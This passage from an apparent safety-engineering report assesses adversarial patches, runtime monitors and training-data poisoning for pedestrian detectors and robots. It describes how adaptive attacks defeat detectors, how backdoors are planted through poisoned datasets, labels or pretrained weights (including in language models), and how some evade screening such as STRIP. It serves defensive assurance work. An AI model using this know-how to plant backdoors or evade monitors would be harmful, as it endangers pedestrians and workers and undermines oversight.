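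A safety engineer needs a value for $q$ to choose between A and B this way, but the security analysis doesn't provide one. A "high" feasibility rating under ISO/SAE 21434 doesn't estimate how many pedestrians will be wearing a patch. The safety and security teams can therefore agree on every measurement and still recommend different detectors. The safety team will choose A if it leaves attacks out, which sets $q$ to zero, and the security team will choose B if it assumes that the attack happens, which sets $q$ to one.

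They only have to decide whether $q$ could plausibly exceed one in 21, which is much easier than finding its exact value. For a fleet of cars it surely couldn't, since attackers would have to target more than one in every 21 pedestrians the fleet meets. In the robot cell, someone who replaces all the vests with adversarial ones brings $q$ close to one at that plant, and A would then miss 60% of the workers who walk in. The average over all plants would still favour A unless attackers were active at about one plant in 21, but that doesn't reduce the risk to workers at the plant under attack.

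Attackers may also prefer easy targets, so choosing B could reduce the number of attacks. Even if B deterred every attack, it would be the better choice only if attackers would have targeted A in more than 3.4% of encounters.

On these figures, B is hard to justify for the cars. It certainly increases the risk to ordinary pedestrians, and its benefit would outweigh that risk only if attacks were extremely common. The case for B is stronger in the robot cell, where it looks reasonable if the plant can't control who supplies the vests.

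### Ways around the choice

The car could run both detectors and brake if either reports a pedestrian. It would then miss only the pedestrians that both detectors miss. However much their mistakes overlap, that is at most 2% normally and at most 20% under attack, which are the miss rates of the better detector in each case. Running both takes more computation and causes more false alarms, because a false detection by either one triggers the brakes.

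MixedNUTS, a method listed on RobustBench for CIFAR-100, blends the outputs of a robust classifier and an ordinary one. It scores 83.1% on ordinary images and 41.8% under an adaptive attack, compared with 75.2% and 42.7% for the leading single network. Blending therefore recovered nearly eight percentage points of accuracy on ordinary images while losing less than one point under attack.

Redundancy works less well if the same attack fools both networks. Li and colleagues computed attacks on one detector and tested them on others, all adversarially trained. One detector, DN-DETR, scored 49.1 on ordinary images and 27.7 when attacked directly. Attacks computed on other detectors reduced its score to about 34 if those detectors had the same backbone, and to between 35 and 36 if they had a different one. A different backbone helps a little, but the transferred attack still lowers the score roughly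 three fifths as much as a direct one.

*AdROD* (2026) describes an ensemble of detectors for driving that selects its output partly by how much its members disagree. The ensemble cut the success rate of patch attacks to about 9% with a modest loss of average precision. The researchers applied the patches digitally, to one object per frame, so the result is weak evidence about printed patches or attacks on several pedestrians at once.

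A different kind of sensor, such as a lidar (a laser scanner), should give more independence. Suppose the car also has a lidar that misses 5% of pedestrians, independently of the camera and regardless of any patch, and the car brakes if either sensor detects someone. A's miss rates fall to 0.1% and 3%, and B's to 0.2% and 1%. The threshold stays at 4.8% because all four rates shrink by the same factor, but the choice between A and B affects one-twentieth as many people.

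Lidar detectors also have weaknesses. Chandorkar, Krink and colleagues (2026), in *Comprehensive Robustness Analysis of LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, found that recent models are as vulnerable to attack as older ones. *LiDAR-SHIELD* (2026) reports that PointPillars, a common detector, keeps only 10.6% of its normal score on a standard driving dataset when an attacker may shift the measured points by up to 10 cm. These attacks alter the lidar data itself, which is much harder than sticking paper on a backpack, but they show that the 5% in the example holds only against attackers who do not attack the lidar.

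A developer could also limit robust training to the classes that matter for safety and accept weaker protection for the rest. In the closest experiment, Li and colleagues retested a method that weights classes during adversarial training, and the weights barely helped. Under attack, Faster R-CNN scored 19.1 with them and 19.0 without. Those weights correct for how often each class appears, however, so weights based on how much each class matters for safety might do better. The idea would not help a system like SMIRK, whose detector has only one class, pedestrians.

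## Tests of runtime detectors and their credit as safety mechanisms

A manufacturer can add a runtime detector, which flags suspicious or unfamiliar inputs during operation, instead of making the network itself resist attacks. The robot cell could then stop the arm when the detector flags a camera image, even if the network reports an empty floor. How much this helps depends on how many of the network's dangerous errors the detector catches, and on whether it still catches them when an attacker tries to evade it.

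### How runtime detectors work

Feature-distance methods use features, the numbers that the network computes internally as it processes an image. Developers store the features of the training images, and in operation the runtime detector measures how far a new image's features are from the stored ones. One version raises an alarm when the distance to the fifth-nearest training image exceeds a set threshold.

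Reconstruction-error methods use a second network, an autoencoder, which compresses an image and then rebuilds it. An autoencoder trained on pictures of the factory floor rebuilds ordinary scenes well and unfamiliar ones badly. A large difference between the original and the rebuilt image triggers the alarm.

The simplest uncertainty score is the network's own confidence. Developers can also run several networks, or one network several times with random parts switched off, and measure how much the answers differ. Confidence is of little use when the network overlooks a worker, because it then reports no detection and so no confidence score to check.

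Consistency checks compare outputs that should agree. If a detector finds a worker in one image but not in the next, a thirtieth of a second later, the worker has probably not left the cell. The checks can also compare different sensors or networks. Aslam, Habib and colleagues (2026), in *Connected Dependability Cage*, propose a vote among several different perception systems in a vehicle, plus a separate check for objects that may be missing from the training data.

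### Unfamiliar inputs, model errors and attacks

An unfamiliar input, an error by the network and an attack can each occur without the others. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, give the example of a traffic-sign detector built for Europe. A Chinese sign is outside the detector's operating conditions, while a rare European sign is inside them but may have too few examples in the training images. The network may also have failed to learn some other sign because of the training settings its developers chose. Comparing images with the training data could reveal the Chinese sign and perhaps the rare one, but not the unlearned sign, because its images look like the training data.

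Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, distinguish between checking the operating conditions, comparing inputs with the training data, and looking for signs that the model itself has made an error. They class adversarial attacks as a cause of errors on familiar inputs, so a runtime detector for unfamiliar inputs may miss them.

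Patch detectors search the image specifically for adversarial patterns and usually blank them out so that the network can recognise the person underneath. But most of these detectors also learn from examples, so they may not recognise a new style of patch, just as a car's camera system may not recognise an overturned truck.

### What a safety mechanism needs

Microchip's *Abbreviations and Definitions* describes a safety mechanism as a technical solution that detects faults or controls failures in order to reach or keep a safe state. A runtime detector fits that description, but engineers can subtract its benefit from the calculated risk only if they know how much it detects. The usual measure is diagnostic coverage. In the form that Schneider Electric gives,

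$$DC=\frac{\lambda_{DD}}{\lambda_{D}}$$

where $\lambda_D$ is the rate of all dangerous failures and $\lambda_{DD}$ is the rate of those that the diagnostics detect. If a circuit has 100 dangerous failures per billion hours and the diagnostics detect 90 of them, the coverage is 90%, and 10 remain undetected.

Diagnostic coverage was devised for random hardware failures. The IEC 61508 definition, as quoted by Schneider Electric, refers to dangerous hardware failures, and ISO 26262 puts its guidance on evaluating coverage in an annex to its hardware part (ISO, 2011). Unlike a random fault, an attacker will look for the failure that the diagnostics are least likely to detect.

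A mechanism with high coverage can still be too slow. Suppose a worker 1.6 m from a robot arm walks towards it at 1.6 m/s, and the arm needs half a second to stop. The worker would reach the arm in one second, so the camera, network, runtime detector and safety controller have a total of half a second to respond. The detector's alarm must also lead to a safe state. Hawkins describes a step that rejects camera images because of poor light, noise or sensor damage, and notes that a rejection could trigger a safe state for the whole vehicle.

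Independence is harder to achieve. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018) illustrates this with a system that compares the readings of two temperature sensors and goes to a safe state if they differ by 5 °C or more. If a single cause makes both sensors wrong by a similar amount, the comparison misses the error. A network and a runtime detector that process the same camera image have a similar weakness, since one printed pattern can affect both.

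Designers who pair learned components with verifiable safety monitors normally forbid the monitors to use the learned components' outputs, according to *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026). The paper relaxes this ban in its own design and derives the conditions under which the safety guarantees still hold. Feature distance and confidence scores depend entirely on the network they are meant to check, so a developer would need a similar argument to claim they are independent.

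The runtime detector can fail too. Analog Devices points out that the machinery standard IEC 62061 treats diagnostics as separate functions, which must either match the safety function in reliability and protection against design errors or be tested regularly. Testing a learned detector would require a set of inputs that should trigger it, including attacks if the safety case relies on it to detect them.

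ISO/PAS 8800 covers learned runtime detectors, because ISO lists "the use of AI as a safety mechanism" among the uses the guidance applies to. Its introduction says that detailed requirements for acceptable risk are not possible across so many applications, so it relies on an argument specific to each project. Hawkins reports that it requires an argument that the chosen measures are effective. A manufacturer who claims 90% coverage must therefore justify the figure and the kinds of error it applies to.

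### Coverage under attack

Suppose again that a network misses 2% of pedestrians normally and 60% of those wearing an adversarial patch. Suppose also that a runtime detector catches 90% of the ordinary misses, but only 20% of the misses caused by a patch designed to defeat the detector too. An ordinary pedestrian then has a 0.2% chance of an undetected miss, and one wearing this patch has a 48% chance.

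If a share $q$ of encounters involves an attack, the overall coverage is

$$DC(q)=\frac{0.9\times0.02(1-q)+0.2\times0.60q}{0.02(1-q)+0.60q}$$

With one attack in 1,000 encounters, the overall figure is 88%. An engineer who sees only this figure would hardly notice the attacks, although an attack makes an undetected miss of a pedestrian 240 times as likely. A safety case should therefore state coverage separately for ordinary errors and for each attack it claims to handle.

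### False alarms

A camera that takes 30 images a second produces 108,000 images an hour. If the runtime detector wrongly rejects 0.1% of them, it raises 108 false alarms an hour, or about one every 33 seconds. To limit the robot cell to one false stop per week of continuous operation, the detector could wrongly reject only about one image in 18 million.

Requiring three alarms in a row would reduce the false alarm rate from 108 an hour to about one in 9,300 hours if false alarms were independent from one image to the next. But glare that causes a false alarm in one image is likely to be there in the next two, so the real improvement would be smaller. The rule also delays the response by two images, or 67 milliseconds. And if the runtime detector has an independent 90% chance of catching an error in each image, it catches the error in all three only 73% of the time.

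Researchers often summarise a runtime detector by its AUROC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen bad input as more suspicious than a randomly chosen good one. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) points out that a deployed system has to use a single threshold, and also reports the percentage of normal inputs that trigger an alarm when the threshold is low enough to catch 95% of the anomalies. This false alarm rate is about 95% for a useless detector and zero for a perfect one. Even a rate of 1%, which would look excellent in a research paper, means 1,080 false alarms an hour in the robot cell.

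A good overall score may also hide poor performance at a realistic threshold. *RAPT* (2026) tested runtime detectors for humanoid robots in simulation and allowed false alarms in only 0.5% of normal episodes. Under this limit, several methods missed many anomalies even though they separated normal from abnormal behaviour reasonably well overall. The paper's new method detected 34 percentage points more of the anomalies than the next-best method.

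### Tests on ordinary errors

Dario and colleagues tested three runtime detectors on a task much like the landing camera's. They trained a small network to find runways in synthetic images and tested it on 2,212 images of 79 other runways. They counted a runway as found only if the predicted box matched it closely, and by that measure the network was wrong on 20% of images.

One runtime detector checked whether the aircraft's position and attitude were within the limits of a normal approach. A second compared four simple properties of the image, such as brightness, with those of the training data. The third compared the network's internal features with those from its correct detections. The percentages below are derived from the published results.

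| Runtime detector | Errors caught | Correct images wrongly rejected | All images rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight position and attitude | 23% | 20% | 21% |
| Image properties | 20% | 19% | 19% |
| Network features | 20% | 8% | 11% |
| All three together | 48% | 39% | 41% |

The combined coverage of 48% is only about 7 percentage points better than chance, since rejecting 41% of the images at random would catch about 41% of the errors. The first two runtime detectors did little better than chance, and only the check on network features did clearly better.

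The comparison is a little unfair to those two, because they test for unsuitable conditions, which the network may handle correctly. On deliberately degraded images, the check on image properties did much better. With the heaviest noise, the network was wrong on 82% of images. The check on image properties rejected every image, while the check on network features caught only 6% of the errors. But with moderate frosted-glass blur, each check caught only about 16% of the errors.

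Dario and colleagues chose simple methods to illustrate their framework, so better methods should improve on these figures. They conclude that the runtime detectors still reject too many good images for use in safety-critical systems. They did not test any attacks.

*Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) addresses the error that matters most in the robot cell, the network's failure to detect a person. Unlike SMIRK's anomaly detector, the paper's runtime detector examines every image, even if the network has reported nobody. It compares the network's features with those of a large general-purpose vision model, and was trained on 64,115 photographs labelled by whether the network had found everyone.

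The network found 64.3% of the people in 2,693 test photographs. It found 84.5% of the people in the images that the runtime detector accepted with its threshold set for 5% false alarms. Three standard methods for spotting unfamiliar inputs raised the figure only to about 65%, presumably because most misses occurred in ordinary photographs.

The improvement was smaller in bad weather, where the share of people found rose from 66.1% to 71.4%. Across six unfamiliar kinds of image, including weather, cartoons and sketches, it rose from 29.1% to 34.2%. The paper's conclusion gives 85% for unfamiliar images too, but its own results contradict this. A false-alarm rate of 5% would mean up to 5,400 alarms an hour in the robot cell.

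Zimmermann and colleagues warn that inputs designed to fool both the network and the vision model could get past their method. Their results are therefore evidence only about ordinary errors.

### Tests against attackers

Attack detection has a discouraging record. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) examined ten detection methods from seven papers and defeated all of them. Some failed even against an attacker who did not know about them. The methods relied on properties that supposedly distinguished adversarial inputs from natural ones, but Carlini and Wagner found that attackers could produce adversarial inputs without those properties.

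*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) says that a proper test requires an adaptive attack that comes after the defence is complete and is limited only by the threat model. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) recounts that seven of nine defences at one 2018 conference had only made it hard to calculate which changes would fool the model. The weakness remained, and researchers found other ways to exploit it.

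Developers then began to test their own defences with adaptive attacks. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) still defeated thirteen defences tested this way. They concluded that such testing cannot be automated, because each attack must be adapted to the defence. A certificate from a standard test suite is therefore weak evidence of robustness.

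Much of this work concerned small digital changes to images rather than printed patches. Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) made the broadest comparison of patch defences in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*. They tested 11 defences across 13 attack methods and 11 object detectors, using 94 patches and 94,000 images. The table shows the average precision (AP50) for people with five of the defences.

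| Defence | Average score under attack | Lowest score | Time per image | Effect of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.7 | 4.6 | None | Not applicable |
| NutNet | 76.5 | 55.8 | 0.07 s | Larger than for DIFFender |
| PAD | 76.1 | 41.0 | 32 s | Small |
| NAPGuard | 75.9 | 46.9 | 0.46 s | Larger than for PAD |
| SAC | 60.9 | 20.6 | 0.04 s | Very large |
| DIFFender | 56.2 | 12.0 | 12 s | Smaller than for NutNet |

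In the column of lowest scores, the figure without a defence is the average for the weakest object detector, while each of the other figures is the lowest score for any combination of detector and attack.

The best defences more than doubled the average score, but the two that held up best against adaptive attacks are also the slowest of the five. At SMIRK's top speed of 70 km/h, a car would travel more than 600 m while PAD processed one image. PAD would have to run hundreds of times faster to process ten images a second.

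According to Zheng and colleagues, PAD resists attack because its complex model makes an effective attack difficult to calculate, and DIFFender resists because its randomness has a similar effect. That explanation should worry an assessor, because the defences that failed in 2018 relied on much the same difficulty. PAD may be more robust than those defences, but one adaptive test is not enough to establish that.

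NAPGuard located patches most accurately, but attacks succeeded least often against NutNet, so accuracy in finding patches is not enough to show how well a detector protects people. In tests with printed patches, PAD sometimes mistook a person for a patch and removed them from the image. If a braking system used such a detector as a safety mechanism, this error could cause the failure the detector was meant to prevent.

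Patches that look natural were harder to detect, though they also did less damage when there was no defence. Against one such design, SAC left the score at 73.5, the same as with no defence, and DIFFender lowered it to 67.5. Training on a wider range of patches raised SAC's score from 4 to 71 against one design that it had not seen in training, although another defence reached only 22 against the same design.

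### How much credit to give

One position is to credit runtime detectors only for natural errors. *Online Out-of-Domain Detection for Automated Driving* (2023) fits this view because it calls the detection of unfamiliar inputs a safety mechanism against the insufficiencies of a network. A manufacturer would need to measure coverage on errors that the actual network makes under realistic operating conditions. If the detector catches every error in a test, 29 independent errors are enough to claim at least 90% coverage with 95% confidence. A claim of at least 99% needs 299 errors. If the network misses 2% of pedestrians, collecting that many errors takes about 15,000 independent encounters with pedestrians.

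The false-alarm rate needs evidence too. To claim less than one false alarm in 1,000 hours with the same confidence, the manufacturer would have to run the system for about 3,000 hours without one. The manufacturer would also have to show that the system reaches its safe state in time, and that the causes of the network's errors don't usually disable the runtime detector as well.

A more ambitious position is to credit the detector against attacks within a stated threat model. For example, the threat model might allow an attacker who has copies of both the network and the runtime detector to place one printed pattern, no larger than A4, on a worker's chest. Independent testers would then design attacks against the finished system. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* recommends counting the defence as beaten on an image if any of the attacks works. If two attacks each succeed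 on a different 30% of images, the failure rate is therefore 60%.

The credit would also need an expiry date, because attacks improve. Tramèr's theorem can expose implausible claims about detecting small digital changes, but not claims about detecting patches.

A mathematical guarantee would last longer because future attacks within its limits could not overturn it. Zheng and colleagues tested two defences guaranteed against a limited number of patches of limited size. Against a single patch on one object detector, both scored about 69, compared with 87 for NutNet, which has no guarantee. A manufacturer might accept the lower score to get this guarantee, but it would not cover a patch larger than the safety case assumes.

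The strictest position gives a runtime detector no credit. The manufacturer may still install one, but calculates the risk as if it were absent. The safety case must then show that the robot cell is safe without the detector, for instance because a light curtain stops the arm, and that the detector creates no new hazard, such as by removing people from images. The advantage is that a successful attack on the detector cannot invalidate the safety case.

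Current evidence better supports crediting runtime detectors for catching some natural faults, such as heavy image noise, than for catching the network's ordinary mistakes. It seems premature to credit a detector against attacks if it uses the same camera as the network, unless it comes with a guarantee or has survived repeated independent attacks. There is a stronger case for crediting a consistency check between the camera and a laser scanner, because the vest doesn't affect the scanner. But if the scanner can find a worker whom the camera misses, it can also stop the arm directly, without the consistency check.

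## Experiments on tampered training data and pretrained models

A runtime detector checks for problems while a system is operating, but an attacker can plant a backdoor much earlier, at any company that helps make the model. Suppose a car maker is developing a model to detect pedestrians. It gathers images from the web and its own test cars, buys others, and pays a labelling firm to draw boxes around the people. Its engineers download a pretrained network, fine-tune it on the labelled images with freely available software, and send the finished model to the cars.

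| Step | What an attacker could do |
|---|---|
| Collecting or buying images | Replace images, or add some that contain a trigger |
| Labelling | Leave out the boxes around people who wear the trigger |
| Downloading a pretrained network | Publish a network that already has a backdoor |
| Running the training software | Change the loss function so that the network learns to ignore the trigger's wearer |
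| Fine-tuning | Poison the smaller dataset used at this stage |
| Delivery | Swap the model file |

Checking the signature on each new model protects a car fairly well against a swapped model file. The earlier development steps are harder to protect because the car maker has no simple way to check the images, labels or weights it receives.

### Replacing images on the web

Many large image datasets are only lists of web addresses and captions. Users download the images themselves, perhaps years after the curators compiled the list. By then some of the domain names have expired, and anyone can buy them and put different images at the old addresses. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, calculated that $60 a year would buy control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images.

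To find out whether such a small share matters, they replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of the dataset and trained an image model on it. They wanted the model to mislabel one chosen picture, and this worked 60% of the time, although the poisoned images made up only 0.00025% of the data. Mislabeling one picture is still a much weaker attack than a backdoor that works on any pedestrian with a badge.

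Carlini and colleagues also bought some of the expired domains and counted more than 800 downloads of the datasets that they could have poisoned. They looked for signs of a real attack in two of the datasets and found none.

### Labels that look right

Lane-keeping systems learn from images in which people have marked the lane boundaries. Han, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Physical Backdoor Attacks to Lane Detection Systems in Autonomous Driving*, assumed an attacker who works for a data vendor or labelling firm and doesn't know which model the customer will train. Their trigger was a pair of traffic cones beside the lane, one upright and one lying on its side. They added the cones to some of the 3,626 training images and marked the lane in those images as bending the wrong way.

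The four models trained with 20 poisoned images were about as accurate as before on ordinary test images. But when the cones were in view, the predicted direction was wrong by 16 to 25 degrees on average, compared with about 3 degrees at most for models trained on clean data. Poisoning 100 images instead of 20 made little difference.

An inspector could have noticed that the lanes in those images were marked wrongly, so Han and colleagues also developed a version with correct labels. Developers usually shrink images before training, and an attacker can alter the full-size image imperceptibly so that it shrinks into a different picture. The inspector sees a correctly labelled right-hand bend, but the network is trained on a left-hand bend with two cones, still labelled as a right-hand bend. Models trained on these images were wrong by 21 to 35 degrees when the cones were present.

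Han and colleagues then tested the backdoored models on two real vehicles. One, a small unmanned vehicle, mistook a right-hand bend for a left-hand one and ran into roadside trees. The researchers present these tests as examples and give no success rate, so the tests show that the attack can work outside the laboratory but not how reliably.

Later triggers are less conspicuous. *Towards Robust Physical-world Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses shapeless marks that resemble mud on the road or the lens. *Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* (2025) reports that a cone activated its backdoor in four real driving scenes, and also tests mud. Real mud might activate such a backdoor with no attacker nearby. The safety team would then investigate a failure on a dirty road and might never suspect tampering.

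### What a random inspection finds

Suppose an attacker has poisoned 100 of a million training images, and an inspector checks a random 1% of the dataset, or 10,000 images. Each poisoned image has a 99% chance of being left out of the sample. The chance that all 100 are left out is about $0.99^{100}$, or 37%, so the sample has about a 63% chance of including at least one.

The inspector must also recognise it. If $f$ is the fraction inspected, $m$ the number of poisoned images and $r$ the chance of recognising one, the probability of finding the attack is approximately

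$$P=1-(1-fr)^m$$

An inspector who recognises half of the poisoned images has a 39% chance of finding one, and this falls to 10% for an inspector who recognises only a tenth of them. An inspector who recognises every poisoned image would need to check about 30,000 images to have a 95% chance of finding one. At ten seconds per image, that would take one person two weeks of work, so inspection time is not the main obstacle.

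An inspector who looks at the full-size lane images will recognize almost none of those that change when they shrink, so $r$ is close to zero. Looking at the shrunken versions, as the network receives them, would reveal the wrong labels. Han and colleagues consider this impractical because the shrinking usually happens inside the training software. It still seems like little extra work for a safety-related detector, since an engineer could save a few thousand of the shrunken images for inspection.

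Even if an inspector could recognize every poisoned image, finding none in a sample of 10,000 from a million images would give 95% confidence only that fewer than about 300 of the million are poisoned.

### How many poisoned examples an attack needs

The effect of 300 tampered examples depends on the model. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights, and added 100, 250 or 500 documents in which gibberish follows a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250 it made models of every size produce gibberish after the trigger, even though the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

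For the largest model, those 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training text. A supplier that guaranteed no more than 0.001% of its text was malicious would still allow about six times as many documents as the attacker needs. A limit stated as a percentage is therefore poor protection for a large dataset. If image models behave the same way, collecting more images wouldn't weaken the attack, but it would make the audit more expensive, because auditing 1% of a hundred million images means checking a million.

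Object detectors seem harder to poison. *BadDet+* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2026) compared attackers who can alter only the data with attackers who also control the training. The data-only attack in the table puts a small blue square on some objects and removes their boxes, as in the earlier orange badge example. An attacker who controls the training can also add a penalty to the loss whenever the network confidently recognises a marked object. The table shows the share of marked objects that the trained detector missed.

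| Detector | Everyday photographs, data only | Everyday photographs, control of training | Real road signs, data only | Real road signs, control of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS | 35% | 97% | 15% | 60% |
| Faster R-CNN | 40% | 98% | 1% | 62% |
| DINO | 97% | 98% | 70% | 85% |
| YOLOv5 | Not tested | Not tested | 36% | 66% |

Dunnett and colleagues conclude that poisoned data alone is an unreliable way to plant a backdoor in a detector. That is fair for three of the four detectors, but DINO learned the backdoor well from data alone. Its average precision on clean images fell by 12 points for everyday photographs, which a buyer would probably notice, but by only about 3 points for road signs.

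A labelling firm's employee can't choose the customer's detector, so the same attack would succeed against some customers and fail against others. A manufacturer can find out how susceptible its own detector is by training it on a poisoned copy of its data. This would also provide a known backdoor for testing any screening method the manufacturer plans to use.

The attacker who controlled training poisoned half of the images. Almost any audit of the training data would reveal this, but a customer who outsources training may receive only the weights.

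### Backdoors in pretrained networks

*BadNets* (2017) describes an early experiment in which researchers trained a road-sign detector on images of US signs, some of them with a sticker about the size of a Post-it note, and labelled the stop signs with the sticker as speed limits. The detector classified more than 90% of such stop signs as speed limits, while its average accuracy on clean images stayed within three percentage points of a detector trained on untampered data. The researchers also photographed a stop sign near their office with a real Post-it note on it, and the detector classified the sign as a speed limit with 95% confidence.

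They then acted as a customer who downloads a backdoored network and adapts it to Swedish signs by keeping the layers that extract features and retraining the later ones on clean images.

| Network for Swedish signs | Clean images | Images with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| From an honest US network | 72.7% | 70.2% |
| From a backdoored US network | 74.9% | 61.6% |
| From a backdoored US network with a strengthened trigger response | 68.3% | 45.1% |

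The backdoor survived in a weaker form. Of the first two networks, the one with the backdoor performed better on clean images, so a customer comparing them on those images would have chosen it.

Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Inject Once Survive Later*, designed a backdoor to survive fine-tuning. They worked with vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output a robot's movements. Fine-tuning changes the parts of such a model that process images and text 100 to 1,000 times less than the parts it changes most, such as the one that produces the movements. They planted the backdoor only in the stable parts. After fine-tuning on clean data, the attack scored 95% on their measure of success in simulation, compared with 11% when they planted the backdoor in the parts that fine-tuning changes most.

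On a real robot arm, with everyday objects such as a blue mug as triggers, the backdoored model completed 28% of its tasks without the trigger and 5% with it. A model without the backdoor completed only 29%, so neither model was ready for factory use. Failing to knock over a bottle is also much less dangerous than hitting a person. The experiment is mainly useful as evidence that ordinary fine-tuning may leave a backdoor in place.

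Brief clean-up training didn't work well on object detectors either. Dunnett and colleagues fine-tuned theirs on 50 or 100 clean images, and in most cases the detectors still missed more than 40% of the marked signs. Souly and colleagues found that longer training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor in a language model, but the speed depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned examples. A manufacturer therefore can't assume that a particular amount of fine-tuning is enough.

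### Backdoors in models that predict or plan

Some driving systems use a video world model to predict how the scene ahead will develop and a second network to plan the car's path from this prediction. In *BadDreamer*, Shuai, Xie and Zeng (2026) poisoned 5% of the short clips used to fine-tune a world model. They inserted an oncoming delivery rider with a yellow helmet into the first four frames of each poisoned clip and left the next four unchanged, so the rider vanishes halfway through.

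After this training, the world model tended to predict an empty road when such a rider appeared. The planning network was trained only on clean data, but it relied on the false prediction and usually planned to drive on. Both errors occurred together in 86% of the test clips. The clips were recorded scenes with an inserted rider, so the experiment did not test whether a moving car's other safeguards would react.

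In this attack the trigger is the potential victim, who doesn't have to carry a suspicious pattern. The poisoned data would still be easy to find. Five percent of the 28,130 training clips is about 1,400, so a random 1% sample would almost certainly contain several poisoned clips. An inspector who played them would see the rider disappear, but might accept them all after looking only at single frames.

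*Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents* (2025) uses the movements of nearby cars as a backdoor trigger. No single image contains the trigger, and an attacker can produce it by driving in a certain way. The researchers tested the attack on five driving agents in simulation.

### What hashes, signatures and records prove

A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and in practice any change to the file produces a different hash. A digital signature adds proof that the holder of a particular key approved the file. Data lineage records where each image came from and who has changed or labelled it. A bill of materials lists the datasets, pretrained networks and software used to build a product.

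| Control | What it proves | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Hash | The file is the one that the publisher hashed | Poison the file before the publisher hashes it |
| Signature | The key's holder approved the file | Poison it before signing, or steal the key |
| Data lineage | The images passed through the recorded companies, if the record is honest | Work for one of those companies |
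| Bill of materials | The product contains the listed components, if the list is honest | Poison a listed component |
| Backdoor screening | A test found no sign of the backdoors it looks for | Design a backdoor that the test misses |
| Retraining from scratch on trusted data | No weights from the supplier remain | Poison the trusted data or the training software |

Hash checks would have stopped the attack through expired domains, because the replaced images would not match the curators' originals. Carlini and colleagues recommended these checks, and the curators of six of the ten datasets they studied adopted them. But hash checks also reject images with harmless changes. In LAION-400M, at least 175 million images had changed noticeably within months of its release, and none of those the researchers looked into appeared malicious. A strict check would have discarded more than two fifths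 of the dataset.

A Wikipedia snapshot can pass a hash check and still contain poisoned data. Volunteers usually remove vandalism from the live site within minutes, but many training datasets use official snapshots instead. Carlini and colleagues found that an attacker can predict when the snapshot software will copy a given article. A false edit made just before that moment stays in the snapshot even after volunteers correct the live page. A later check of the snapshot's hash will pass because the file is authentic.

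People also have to check the hashes. In 2017, *BadNets* examined a popular repository of pretrained networks and found 22 entries without a hash. For another network, the published hash didn't match the file, and none of the 24 user comments mentioned the mismatch. The paper suggests that somebody updated the file and forgot to update the hash, but users who ignore a harmless mismatch would also ignore a malicious one.

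Lineage records and bills of materials are more useful after tampering is discovered. If a car maker learns that someone at a labelling firm planted a trigger, it can look up which images the firm handled, which models were trained on them and which cars run those models. Without these records, it might have to suspect every model.

### Screening a model for backdoors

*STRIP* (2019) describes the screening test that EASA cites. The test blends an incoming image with many clean images and runs the classifier on each mixture. For an ordinary stop sign, the predictions should vary across the mixtures. If the stop sign has a trigger, the prediction may be "speed limit" nearly every time.

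The test measures this variety by entropy:

$$H=-\sum_i y_i\log_2 y_i$$

Here $y_i$ is the probability that the network assigns to class $i$. With four classes, equal probabilities give an entropy of 2 bits, while 97% for one class and 1% for each of the others gives about 0.24 bits. STRIP averages the entropy over the mixtures and rejects an image if this average is unusually low.

An attacker who knows about the test can design an attack to evade it. *Live Trojan Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes training a model so that images with and without the trigger have nearly identical entropy. The attack still worked on 95% of images with the trigger, and accuracy on clean images was 97%. *Backdoor Attack with Invisible Triggers Based on Model Architecture Modification* (2024) describes a backdoor hidden in the network's structure, and STRIP flagged none of 20 test images with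 the trigger.

STRIP also needs a classifier. Han and colleagues point out that it does not apply to a lane detector, which outputs positions rather than classes. The same objection holds for the landing camera that outlines a runway, unless STRIP is adapted. Han and colleagues also tried a method that removes rarely active neurons from their lane detector and then fine-tunes the network. Removing a few neurons left the backdoor working, and removing many ruined the accuracy on clean images as well.

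Screens for object detectors have to cover several kinds of backdoor. *ODPure* (2026), which proposes a defence for such detectors, distinguishes triggers that make the detector misclassify an object, miss it or report one that isn't there.

*Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) screens object detection models for backdoors instead of checking each input. The method runs a model on clean images and measures each class's share of the candidate boxes before the software removes duplicates. In a model without a backdoor, these shares resemble the class frequencies in the training data, and backdoor training tends to shift them. The method correctly classified 97% of 288 models as clean or backdoored, about 27 percentage points more than the best competing method.

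That figure is probably optimistic for new models, because Wang and colleagues chose the threshold that worked best on the same 288 models. Their backdoors also affected every object in the scene, while a badge that hides only its wearer might shift the class shares less. The method also can't work on a single-class detector like SMIRK's, because all of its candidate boxes are pedestrians, whether or not it has a backdoor.

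A manufacturer could use such screens to catch careless attackers, but a clean result is weak evidence that a capable attacker has not planted a backdoor, even leaving aside the provably undetectable ones. Retraining from scratch on trusted data gives more assurance about the weights, but the manufacturer then loses the main benefit of a pretrained network, which is needing fewer images of its own.

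### Duties along the supply chain

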